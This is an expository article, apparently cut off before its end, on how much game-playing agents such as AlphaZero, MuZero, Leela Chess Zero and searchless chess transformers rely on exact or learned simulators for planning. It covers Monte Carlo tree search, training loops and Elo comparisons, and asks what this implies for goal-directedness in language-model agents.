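# How much game-agent planning depends on exact or learned environment simulators

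## Simulators, planning and goal-directedness: the terms of the question

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing an action by first working out what each available action would lead to. A chess program makes a move on an internal copy of the board, evaluates the resulting position, then takes the move back and tries another. The python-chess library has one command to make a move and another to undo it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that the program AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second. An AI agent that emails a customer can redraft the message any number of times, but it cannot send the message, read the customer's reaction and then unsend it before deciding what to send.

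DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by looking ahead with the exact rules, guided by a neural network that it trained by playing against itself. Its successor, MuZero, runs a similar search inside a model of the game learned from experience. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) applied MuZero to 57 Atari video games and the three board games. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, reading observations and issuing actions toward a goal stated in text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives running code, calling outside software and messaging other agents as examples of such actions.

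AlphaZero's play looks purposeful. Much of that appearance may come from the exact copy of the game that AlphaZero can experiment on, and little from the agent itself. Testing this idea requires some terms, most of them from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards.

### States, actions and values in a small game

Noughts and crosses is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the agent plays X, it is X's turn, and the opponent picks at random among the empty squares. With the squares numbered 0 to 8 from the top left, and numbers standing in the empty ones, the position is:

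```
O 1 O
O X X
X 7 8
```

The state is this arrangement of marks. The agent's three actions are marking square 1, 7 or 8. The transition leads from a state and an action to the next state in which the agent must choose. Here it includes the opponent's random reply, so each action leads to two possible next states, each with probability one half. The reward is +1 when X completes a line, −1 when O does, and 0 otherwise.

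Square 1 blocks O's top row and threatens the middle column. Half the time O answers at 7 and the game ends in a draw; otherwise O answers at 8 and X wins at 7. Square 1 is therefore worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Square 7 creates two threats but leaves the top row open, so O and X each win half the time, for an average of 0. Square 8 also leaves the top row open, and X can then draw at best, so it is worth −0.5.

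A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, which depends on its policy. This state has a value of 0.5 if the agent always picks square 1, and 0 if it picks at random.

The formal name for the whole structure is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write it as a tuple:

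$$\mathcal{M} = \{\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma, p_0\}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $\mathcal{T}(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\mathcal{R}(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step. The starting state comes from the distribution $p_0$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count; in board games it is 1, since a late win is as good as an early one. The value of taking action $a$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards is then

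$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{R}(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

where $V^{\pi}(s')$, the value of the next state, is the average of $Q^{\pi}(s',a')$ over the actions $a'$ that the policy might choose there. The figures 0.5, 0 and −0.5 are this formula applied by hand.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include any history that matters. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, notes that chess and Go break this condition when their repetition rules apply, because those rules depend on earlier positions. The remedy is to add this history to the state. In chess, AlphaZero's network receives repetition counts and castling rights along with the piece positions.

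### Exact simulators, learned models and the real environment

Calculating those three values required only the transitions and rewards, which a simulator supplies, so nobody had to play a move. A simulator is anything that returns the next state for a given state and action, and that a program can query without acting in the real environment.

An exact simulator implements the rules that define the environment, such as the rules of noughts and crosses, so its predictions are always correct if the code has no bugs. A learned model is a simulator trained on experience, and it can be wrong. Writers on language models usually call it a "world model". Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives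 there and choose the best.

An exact simulator reproduces the rules of a game, but the rules don't determine which move an opponent will choose. All the uncertainty in the worked example came from the opponent, modelled as choosing squares at random. AlphaZero chooses the moves for both sides during its search, so each line of play it examines follows the rules exactly but relies on a guess about the opponent's moves.

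Unlike a simulator, the real environment can be queried only from wherever the last action led or, at best, from the start of a new episode. Moerland and colleagues call this irreversible access. They define a model as something a program can query about any state in any order, which lets the program start from the same state repeatedly. They also distinguish models that return all possible next states with their probabilities from models that return one next state drawn at random. Monte Carlo tree search, the lookahead procedure of AlphaZero and MuZero, can work with the random draws. The most informative kind of access is typically the hardest to get, while irreversible access is available in any environment where an agent can act.

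This sense of "reversible" is stricter than the everyday one, and the difference matters for language-model agents because most of their actions can be undone in the everyday sense. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) relays Anthropic's figure that only 0.8% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But an agent that edits a file and then restores the old version has still acted on the real system to find out what would happen. If a colleague read the edited file in the meantime, restoring the old version does not undo that. An agent that tests its edit in a disposable copy of the system is much closer to the chess program.

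Settings can also be closed or open, which is a separate question from who has a simulator. A closed setting has a fixed list of actions, fixed dynamics, and a defined end and score. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a software library of games, defines a game similarly, as a finite set of players, a finite set of actions, a set of completed histories of play, and a function that gives every player a number for each completed history. An open setting, such as the live web or an office, leaves some of this unspecified. The emailing agent could write almost any text, the customer could respond in almost any way, and there may be no agreed score for how well the exchange went.

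A closed setting does not guarantee a simulator. Atari games are closed, yet MuZero received no simulator of them and had to learn a model. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that planning algorithms could not be applied directly to real-world domains such as "intelligent assistants", robotics and industrial control, because their dynamics were not known.

### The four services of a simulator

Schrittwieser and colleagues list three ways AlphaZero uses the rules of the game during search: to produce the next position, to supply the legal moves, and to determine when a game has ended and with what result. The search must also be able to return to an earlier position and try a different branch, which requires copying or restoring states without affecting the real game.

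The OpenSpiel library provides all four as function calls. Its *Core API Reference* lists most of them, and the project's *API reference* on GitHub lists the end test. According to the project, some games can't undo a move, and calling undo in them raises an error. Copying the state before a move achieves the same result as undoing it, since OpenSpiel guarantees that changes to a copy don't affect the original.

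| Service | OpenSpiel call | In the position above | For an agent about to send an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next states | `child` | The board after X takes square 1 | Nothing returns the recipient's reaction in advance |
| Legal actions | `legal_actions` | Squares 1, 7 and 8 | The tools form a list; the possible messages do not |
| End test and score | `is_terminal` and the utility function | A completed line or a full board; +1, 0 or −1 | Somebody has to judge whether the message worked |
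| Copying and resetting | `clone` | A spare board for trying square 7 | A sent message stays sent |

A system may provide only some of these services. For instance, a sandbox copy of a company's website would give an agent next states and resets, but no way to test whether a customer ended up satisfied.

The end test and score also define the agent's goal. The other services describe what can happen, while the score ranks the possible endings. If we reverse the signs in the worked example, a line of X's loses the agent a point and a line of O's earns one. The board, legal moves and random opponent stay the same. Squares 1, 7 and 8 are now worth −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the same calculation that chose square 1 now chooses square 8, which gives O its best chance of winning. An observer would say that the two agents have opposite goals, although they differ only in the sign of the score.

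AlphaZero uses the final score of a game (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win) in two ways. The search uses it to value any finished game it reaches, and Silver and colleagues trained the network to predict it. The trained network therefore retains information about the goal even when no simulator is running. A language-model agent gets its goal as text, and its environment need not compute whether the agent has met that goal.

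### Two versions of the claim

As a working definition, a system is goal-directed to the degree that it acts because of the expected effect on some outcome. Most of the difficulty is in the word "because". Suppose three programs all put X in square 1: a calculator that works out the values as above, a lookup table filled in with the calculator's answers, and a fixed rule that always takes the lowest-numbered empty square. We can't tell them apart from that one move, but we can by reversing the score. The calculator switches to square 8 at once, while the lookup table keeps giving square 1 until someone refills it, and the fixed rule never changes.

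The fixed rule is clearly not directed at winning. The lookup table is harder to classify, because outcomes determined its entries when it was built but don't affect its choices during play. A trained network that plays its top-ranked move without lookahead is similar to the table, except that it must also choose moves in positions that did not occur in training.

AlphaZero chooses a move using a simulator, a search procedure and a learned network. The simulator returns the consequences of moves, the search procedure picks which consequences to examine and compares them, and the network estimates policy and value. Moerland and colleagues distinguish planning from learning by what the system stores. Planning stores a temporary solution for some states, such as those reachable from the current one, whereas learning stores a permanent solution meant for all states. They class AlphaZero as model-based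 reinforcement learning because it keeps a permanent solution and also uses a model.

The claim that the simulator supplies the goal-directedness could mean two things. If it is a causal claim, the purposeful behaviour should disappear when the simulator is removed. An experimenter can test this, but has to specify when the simulator is removed. An agent that loses it only during play still has a network that was trained on simulated games using thousands of processors, and that network would not exist if the simulator had been removed from training as well. Language-model agents usually start without a reliable simulator, so the experimenter has to test the claim by adding one.

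The strength of game programs is usually measured by Elo rating. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points therefore means an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Elo is imperfect evidence of goal-directedness, because a program that drops several hundred points without its simulator may still be trying to win but succeeding less often.

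The attributive version of the claim is that the purposefulness belongs to the simulator and not to the agent. The standard formalism lends this some support, because in Plaat's account the agent's goal is to maximise rewards that the environment returns, which puts the source of the goal outside the agent. Experiments are relevant to this version but don't settle it. If play collapses when the simulator is removed, the simulator was necessary, but that doesn't show that the purposefulness belongs to it. A human player who could neither see the board nor remember the position would also play aimlessly, yet few people would attribute the player's purposefulness to the board.

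## How AlphaZero searches with the exact rules

During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation plays one line of moves on a separate copy of the game, starting from the current position and stopping at a position the program has not yet examined. The program stores the results in a tree whose root is the current position. Each examined position is a node, and each legal move from it is an edge. This method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), is older than AlphaZero.

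In the older form of Monte Carlo tree search, described in the lecture slides *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero* (Straka, 2024), each simulation continued to the end of a game, usually with fast and partly random moves. The rules then gave the result, so every value in the tree came from the scores of finished games. AlphaGo, the first DeepMind program to beat professional Go players, combined these playouts with estimates from a neural network. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the playouts (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017), and AlphaZero kept that design. The exact rules still generate every position in AlphaZero's tree, but most simulations stop in the middle of a game, where only the network provides an estimate of who is ahead.

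### One simulation

The network, with weights $\theta$, takes a position $s$ and returns $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move, and $v$ estimates the final result for the player to move. Each edge of the tree stores four numbers: the prior $P(s,a)$, which is the network's probability for move $a$; the visit count $N(s,a)$, which is the number of simulations that have passed through the edge; the total value $W(s,a)$ of those simulations; and their mean value $Q(s,a) = W(s,a)/N(s,a)$.

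A simulation then runs through four steps.

1. Selection. The program copies the game and walks down the tree from the root. At each node it picks the edge with the highest score under the rule given below, plays that move on the copy, and goes on until it arrives at a position that the tree does not yet cover.
2. Expansion. The program adds an edge for each legal move in the new position, with zero visits and with the network's probability as its prior.
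3. Evaluation. The network's $v$ becomes the result of the simulation. (One call to the network supplies both $v$ and the priors of the previous step.) If the game is over, the program takes the actual result from the rules instead, and has nothing to expand.
4. Backup. The result travels back up the path. Every edge on it gains one visit, adds the result to its total and recomputes its mean.

As the search passes a result back up the tree, it switches the value to the other player's viewpoint at each level, because whatever helps one player hurts the other. On a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, a value of 0.8 for one side enters the opponent's edges as 0.2. This makes the search favour strong replies at the opponent's nodes as well as strong moves at its own.

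### The selection rule

At a node $s$, the program selects the move

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the move so far. The other term is an exploration bonus proportional to the network's prior $P(s,a)$, so the search tries moves with high priors early. The bonus also scales with the square root of $\sum_b N(s,b)$, the total number of visits to all moves at this node, so it grows slowly while the search visits other moves. Dividing by $1 + N(s,a)$ shrinks it each time the move itself is visited. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the bonus relative to the average. Early in a search the bonus dominates, so simulations largely follow the network's priors, but later the averages have more influence.

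*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) credits the rule, PUCT, to Rosin (2011), with later refinements by the DeepMind team. The value of $c$ actually grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of visits to the node, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800 visits and 5.2 after a million. Straka remarks that no public experiments support these numbers. They also depend on the scale of the values, and *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* starts $c$ at 2.5 because its values span a wider range.

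Earlier tree searches mostly used a rule named UCT, which has no prior in its bonus and normally tries every move at least once. With AlphaZero's rule, a search can end without ever trying a move that has a very low prior.

### A worked example

Suppose that ten simulations have passed through the moves A, B and C at the root, and that values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. With $c = 1.25$ and $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, the scores are:

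| Move | Prior | Visits | Mean value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

For B, the bonus is 1.25 × 0.3 × 3.16 / 3 ≈ 0.40. The eleventh simulation therefore goes to B, although the network's prior for A is twice as high.

Suppose B is a check to which the opponent has one legal reply. The two earlier simulations through B evaluated the positions after the check and after the reply. The network valued them at 0.50 and 0.60, for an average of 0.55. The new simulation goes one move further and reaches checkmate. The search scores this position as 1, a win under the rules, without using the network. B's mean value rises to (0.50 + 0.60 + 1) / 3 = 0.70.

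The network had rated B as barely better than even, but B wins by force, and a single simulation that reached checkmate revealed the error. If the network, rather than the rules, had scored the checkmate, and had given it 0.60 like the position before, B would have risen only to about 0.57. The network's weights have not changed at this point. The correction is stored in the search tree and affects the next simulation, because B's score is now about 1.01 against 0.81 for A.

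The correction is only partial, though. B is a certain win, yet its value is 0.70 because the two mistaken estimates still count in the average. The alpha-beta search of traditional chess programs would have assigned B the value of a win immediately, since it passes the best result for the side to move up the tree and ignores the rest. Silver and colleagues suggest in the 2017 AlphaZero preprint that averaging may suit a neural network better because the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel in an average over many positions, while an alpha-beta search carries the largest of them up to the root. With enough simulations the two approaches should still agree, because, as Schrittwieser and colleagues note, AlphaZero's kind of tree search converges to the value under best play by both sides.

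### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest mean value, which might rest on a few lucky evaluations. If the search in the example stopped after eleven simulations, AlphaZero would play A, with 7 visits to B's 3, and miss the win. Five more simulations that reach the mate would give B the most visits. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) shows a real case from a game against the chess program Stockfish, with snapshots of one search from 100 simulations to a million. The search gives weight to a pawn move to c6 before AlphaZero settles on a pawn move to d5.

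The shares of visits at the root form a policy in their own right, which the papers write as $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) gives this policy a precise meaning: the visit shares approximate the policy that earns the highest expected value after a penalty for straying from the network's prior. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the same policy more simply, as the one that makes the selection scores of all moves equal. This is easy to see from the rule. Whichever move has the highest score gets the next visit, the visit shrinks its bonus, and so the scores even out. If $N$ is the total number of visits and every score equals some number $u$, then for large $N$

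$$\pi(a) \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{P(s,a)}{u - Q(s,a)}$$

with $u$ set so that the shares add up to 1. A move gets many visits if the network proposed it or if its value is close to $u$. As $N$ grows, $u$ sinks towards the highest value on offer, and the best move takes nearly all the visits whatever its prior was, provided the prior was not zero.

If the search in the example continues to 800 simulations and the values settle at 0.50 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.40 for C, the formula gives visit shares of about 6%, 93% and 1%. The network's initial probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%.

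### Where the rules enter

DeepMind's published pseudocode, which a GitHub user, erenon (2018), reposted as *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, shows how the search uses the rules for transitions, legal actions and termination. (MuZero substitutes a learned network for all three inside its search tree.)

AlphaZero's search uses the game's rules to compute the result of each move in the selection phase. The pseudocode clones the game at the start of each simulation and applies the selected moves to the clone in order. The resulting position is exactly the one those moves would produce on a real board, so no error builds up, however long the sequence.

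AlphaZero uses the list of legal actions to restrict the priors. Its chess network has 4,672 outputs, one for each way a piece could move from a given square, and in any position nearly all of these moves are illegal. The program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The network in the example might have put 0.30 on A, 0.15 on B, 0.05 on C and the other half of its probability on illegal moves; after rescaling, the priors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This step matters most at the beginning of training. An average chess position has about 35 legal moves, so an untrained network that spread its probability evenly over the outputs would put less than 1% of it on legal moves.

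Termination stops a simulation from continuing past the end of the game and replaces the network's estimate with the true result, as happened with the checkmate. The pseudocode omits this step and sends every new position to the network. This is presumably a simplification, since both Schrittwieser and colleagues and the AlphaZero preprint describe the step. A program that followed the pseudocode exactly would not make the correction in the worked example.

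AlphaZero also uses the rules outside the search, to score the games it plays against itself in training. Its designers had to settle some points that the ordinary rules leave open. They counted chess and shogi games that went on too long as draws. People playing Go normally agree on the score once the territories are clear, but a program's games may stop before then. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result for any final board.

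The last two uses listed in the preprint are minor. The rules determine how the program encodes positions and moves for the network, and the typical number of legal moves in a game sets the scale of the random noise that the program adds during training. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero used no other knowledge of the games, except that its network's layout matches the grid of the board.

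### The training loop

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, and its first moves are no better than chance. From there, training alternates between playing and fitting.

In self-play, the program uses the latest network to search for both sides. For the first 30 moves of a game it draws each move at random in proportion to the visit counts, which keeps the games varied, and after that it plays the most visited move. It records the visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ for each position. When the game ends, the rules supply the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1 from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it was in that position. A separate process meanwhile draws batches of 4,096 positions from the most recent million games and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

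$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ equal the visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The third discourages large weights to prevent overfitting. Its $c$ is a small constant unrelated to the $c$ in the selection rule. For chess, training took 700,000 such adjustments, 44 million games and about nine hours.

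In the same example, if the player to move went on to win and the network had rated the position as even, then $z = 1$, $v = 0$ and the squared error is 1. The visit shares were 0.06, 0.93 and 0.01 against priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the cross-entropy is about 1.17. It would fall to 0.28 if the priors matched the shares exactly. Training adjusts the weights to bring the priors closer to the shares, so in similar positions the network will tend to propose B before any search. The next search starts from these better priors and values and can improve on them again. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

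Both targets in the loss depend on the rules. The rules generate every position in the game and score the final one, which gives $z$. They affect $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ less directly. The visit shares follow from the values in the search tree, where the rules determine the legal moves, the resulting positions, and the exact score of any line that reaches the end of a game. The network supplies the remaining values and the priors. But its weights start out random and hold no information about who is winning, so everything it later learns about winning must have come from the scores of finished games, either through $z$ or through search lines that reached the end of a game.

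Reversing the sign of the score, as in the noughts-and-crosses example, would therefore change the network as well as the search. The same loop would train the network to give the highest probabilities to moves that lead to its own side being checkmated.

### What the rules do not supply

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) points out that every game of perfect information has an optimal value function, which gives the result of each position under perfect play. In principle, a program could compute this function from the rules by working backwards through all possible sequences of moves. There are roughly $b^d$ sequences, where $b$ is the number of legal moves in a position and $d$ is the length of a game. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 turns, which gives more than $10^{123}$ sequences.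 Go has about 250 legal moves and lasts about 150 turns, which gives more than $10^{359}$. A program can solve noughts and crosses by using a simulator to try every sequence, but for chess or Go it needs two things that it cannot get from any feasible number of queries to the rules.

Until a game ends, the exact rules show only that it is still going on, not which side is doing better. AlphaZero's $v$ estimates this, so the search can stop after a few moves instead of playing every line out. Traditional programs judge unfinished positions differently. The 2016 version of Stockfish used a formula, designed and tuned by people, that included material, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish had the same exact rules as AlphaZero and examined about 60 million positions a second to AlphaZero's 60,000, yet it won only 6 games out of 1,000 and lost 155 in the match that Silver and colleagues reported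 in 2018. The hardware differed too, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of any one component, but the simulator can't explain the difference in results because both programs used the same rules.

The search also needs a way to choose which moves to examine. A simulator can compute the result of any move, but it can't rank moves by how much they deserve examination. AlphaZero relies mostly on the prior for this. Its pseudocode gives an unvisited move a value of 0, the same as a loss, so the move's first visit depends entirely on the exploration bonus. After 800 simulations, that bonus is about $1.29 \times \sqrt{800} \approx 36$ times the prior. If some other move has an average value of 0.5, a move with a prior below about 1.4% never gets a visit, so the search can't discover that it wins. Longer searches lower this threshold. In training, AlphaZero also mixes random noise into the priors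 at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that neglected moves are occasionally tried.

*Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position in which the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, gives a prior of 50.4% to a losing move. The network's value estimate correctly favors the winning move, giving it a 90.3% chance of success, so once a search visits that move, the high estimate favors returning to it. In another position from the paper, Leela had not found the winning sequence after searching more than a million nodes, although an alpha-beta search would typically find such a forced mate almost instantly.

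*Chess AI* (2021) describes a harder puzzle in which Leela examined 60 million positions and missed a forced mate. Of those positions, 92.5% came after a capture on e3, to which the network had given a prior of 15.8%. Only 7.4% came after the check on f6 that begins the mate, whose prior was also 7.4%. The priors are only part of the paper's explanation. The mating line includes a sacrifice by a side already behind in material, so the estimates along it look bad until the search reaches the mate. People chose these puzzles for their difficulty, so they don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary games. Leela had the exact rules of chess throughout, and they would have given the correct position after every move of the mating line and scored the final one as a win, but the search ran too few simulations along that line to reach the mate.

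## How much of AlphaZero's strength comes from lookahead

The most direct test of lookahead is to switch it off and let the network play its top-ranked move. Silver and colleagues ran this test in 2017 on AlphaGo Zero, after training it for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. In a tournament of Go programs, the full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with 5 seconds of search per move, while the network alone reached 3,055.

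AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, in 2015, had an Elo rating of 3,144 in the same tournament. By the Elo formula, AlphaGo Zero's raw network should score about 37% against it. One pass through that network therefore came close to matching a tree search run on 176 graphics processors.

The gap between the raw network and the full program is 2,130 points, which gives the raw network an expected score of

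$$\frac{1}{1+10^{2130/400}} \approx \frac{1}{211{,}000}$$

or about one win in 211,000 games. This figure is an extrapolation. A rating gap that large comes from a chain of players in between, and adding up the links assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a correspondingly larger margin. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, measured a smaller gap directly. They worked with KataGo, an open-source Go program of the AlphaZero type. Its network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against an older KataGo network that ran 1,600 simulations a move, which puts the gap at about 823 points. With a gap of 2,130 points, 3,200 games would most likely have produced no wins at all. We can safely conclude that the full AlphaGo Zero would almost never lose to its raw network, but not that the odds are 211,000 to one.

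### No lookahead, one move and 400 simulations

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) rated three forms each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero at chess. The first plays the policy network's top move. The second uses only the value estimates, so it looks one move ahead by trying each legal move on a copy of the board and comparing the resulting positions. The third runs the usual tree search with 400 simulations.

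| Player | AlphaZero, Elo | AlphaZero, puzzles solved | Leela, Elo | Leela, puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network only | 1,777 | 56.1% | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Value network, one move ahead | 1,992 | 82.0% | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% | 2,858 | 99.6% |

Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network, which on its own would score about 2% against the full program. Looking one move ahead accounts for 215 of those points, but part of that gain may come from the network's value estimates being better than its policy, because the one-move player chooses moves using the value estimates instead of the policy.

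The gap is much smaller in chess than in Go, but this doesn't show that lookahead matters less in chess, because the search in the Go tournament was far longer. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds during its first, shorter training run, so 5 seconds would allow 20,000 at that speed, and perhaps half as many with the larger network used in the tournament. Strong chess players also draw many of their games, which compresses the Elo scale, as Silver and colleagues noted in the 2017 AlphaZero preprint.

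### What more thinking time buys

The same preprint measured playing strength at different thinking times and found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did in chess or the champion program Elmo did in shogi. In a 100-game chess match at one minute a move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72 games. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. As in their 1,000-game match, the number of queries to the exact rules was a poor predictor of strength. AlphaZero did not necessarily do less computing, though, because each position it searched required a pass through a large neural network.

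Wang and colleagues estimated how KataGo's strength in Go depends on search, using a scale on which the best human player in 2022 had 3,845 points. Without search, the network rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. Eight simulations per move raised it to about 3,063, which would place it among the top 500 players in the world, and 512 simulations raised it to about 4,500. Each doubling between 8 and 512 simulations thus added about 240 points. For an older KataGo network, their extrapolation from 1,600 to 80,000 simulations implies about 150 points per doubling. These figures depend on long chains of comparisons between programs, but they clearly show that KataGo's network can compete with professionals without lookahead and needs lookahead to surpass them all.

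Results in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, show how much the gain also depends on the policy that guides the search. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a trained policy network with search won between 81.1% and 99.6% of games on a 13×13 board against the same network without search. But a symbolic heuristic beat the network in every game, both when neither used search and when both did, across all five training runs and every amount of search in the experiment.

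### Trading training for search

If a network can do part of the work of a search, a program with a better-trained network should need less search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search extra training can replace. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training, and had every snapshot play every other snapshot for the same board size. For the 9×9 board, he then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes per move.

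Ten times as much computing in training replaced about 15 times as much computing at play. Along a line of equal strength, this means

$$C_{\text{search}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}$$

since $\log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$. For example, if a network needs 64 nodes a move to reach a certain rating, a network of the same size with ten times the training would need only about four. The trade continues until the search has shrunk to a single node, at which point there is no lookahead left to remove.

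The result surprised Jones, because search during play seemed to take so much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position it might encounter.

Jones also found that strength in Hex rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, up to perfect play. Nobody has shown that Go scales at the same rate, and a 9×9 Hex board is small enough for an existing program to play perfectly. If Go did scale at that rate, AlphaGo Zero's raw network would need roughly 18,000 times as much training to gain 2,130 points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar scaling with training compute in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago.

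The raw networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero may also understate what a network can do alone, because DeepMind built them for use in a search. A smaller network runs faster, so a search can examine more positions in the same time. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) suggests that DeepMind could have reached higher ratings in the same training time with networks up to 100 times larger, if its scaling laws for Connect Four and Pentago also apply to Go, chess and shogi.

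### Grandmaster-level chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate each legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained the transformer to predict these estimates from the position and the move. The largest version had 270 million parameters.

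The program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It needs a list of legal moves, but it never computes the position that a move would lead to.

In blitz (fast) games on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, it reached only 2,299. They suggest several reasons for the difference. People tend to resign lost positions, whereas programs play on and give the network more chances to go wrong. Programs may also exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively, and the two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also rated 2,299 in the tournament that produced the table above, 171 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations and 412 below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training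 data.

The model solved 95.4% of the puzzles, nearly matching the 95.6% solved by AlphaZero with search. A solution counted only if every move in the sequence was correct. Memorization can't explain this result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

The network had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's estimates did not distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five, because Ruoss and colleagues recorded both as a 100% chance of winning. When several moves tied for best, the program could start on one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and end up drawing or even losing. They therefore added a rule that if both the network and Stockfish gave the network's top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the program played the move Stockfish preferred. The program also had to check whether its next move would cause a draw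 by repetition, since the network receives only the current position. The version that played on Lichess was therefore not entirely free of search, which it needed to carry winning plans through to the end.

Other networks have since done as well or better with less computing. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained the Chessformer, a 243-million-parameter network that rated 2,347 when it played its policy's top move. It used about one-thirtieth as much computing per move as Ruoss and colleagues' largest model. Looking one move ahead with its value estimates raised its rating by only 38 points, to 2,385, compared with a gain of 215 for AlphaZero. We would expect such a small gain if the policy already captures most of what a one-move lookahead would reveal. In 2026, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* described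 Leela's BT4 network as grandmaster-level with its policy alone. Without search, BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100, though five games are too few to establish a rating. Researchers have also looked for lookahead inside such networks. If it exists there, switching off the external search does not remove all lookahead.

### Removing the simulator from play but not from training

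All of these searchless players learned from the results of searches. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the share of visits that its own tree search gave each move. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on estimates from Stockfish, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) did the same with Stockfish 17. The Chessformer learned from 500 million games in which an earlier network had searched 600 nodes before each move. BT4 belongs to a family of networks that learn from tree search and self-play, as AlphaZero did.

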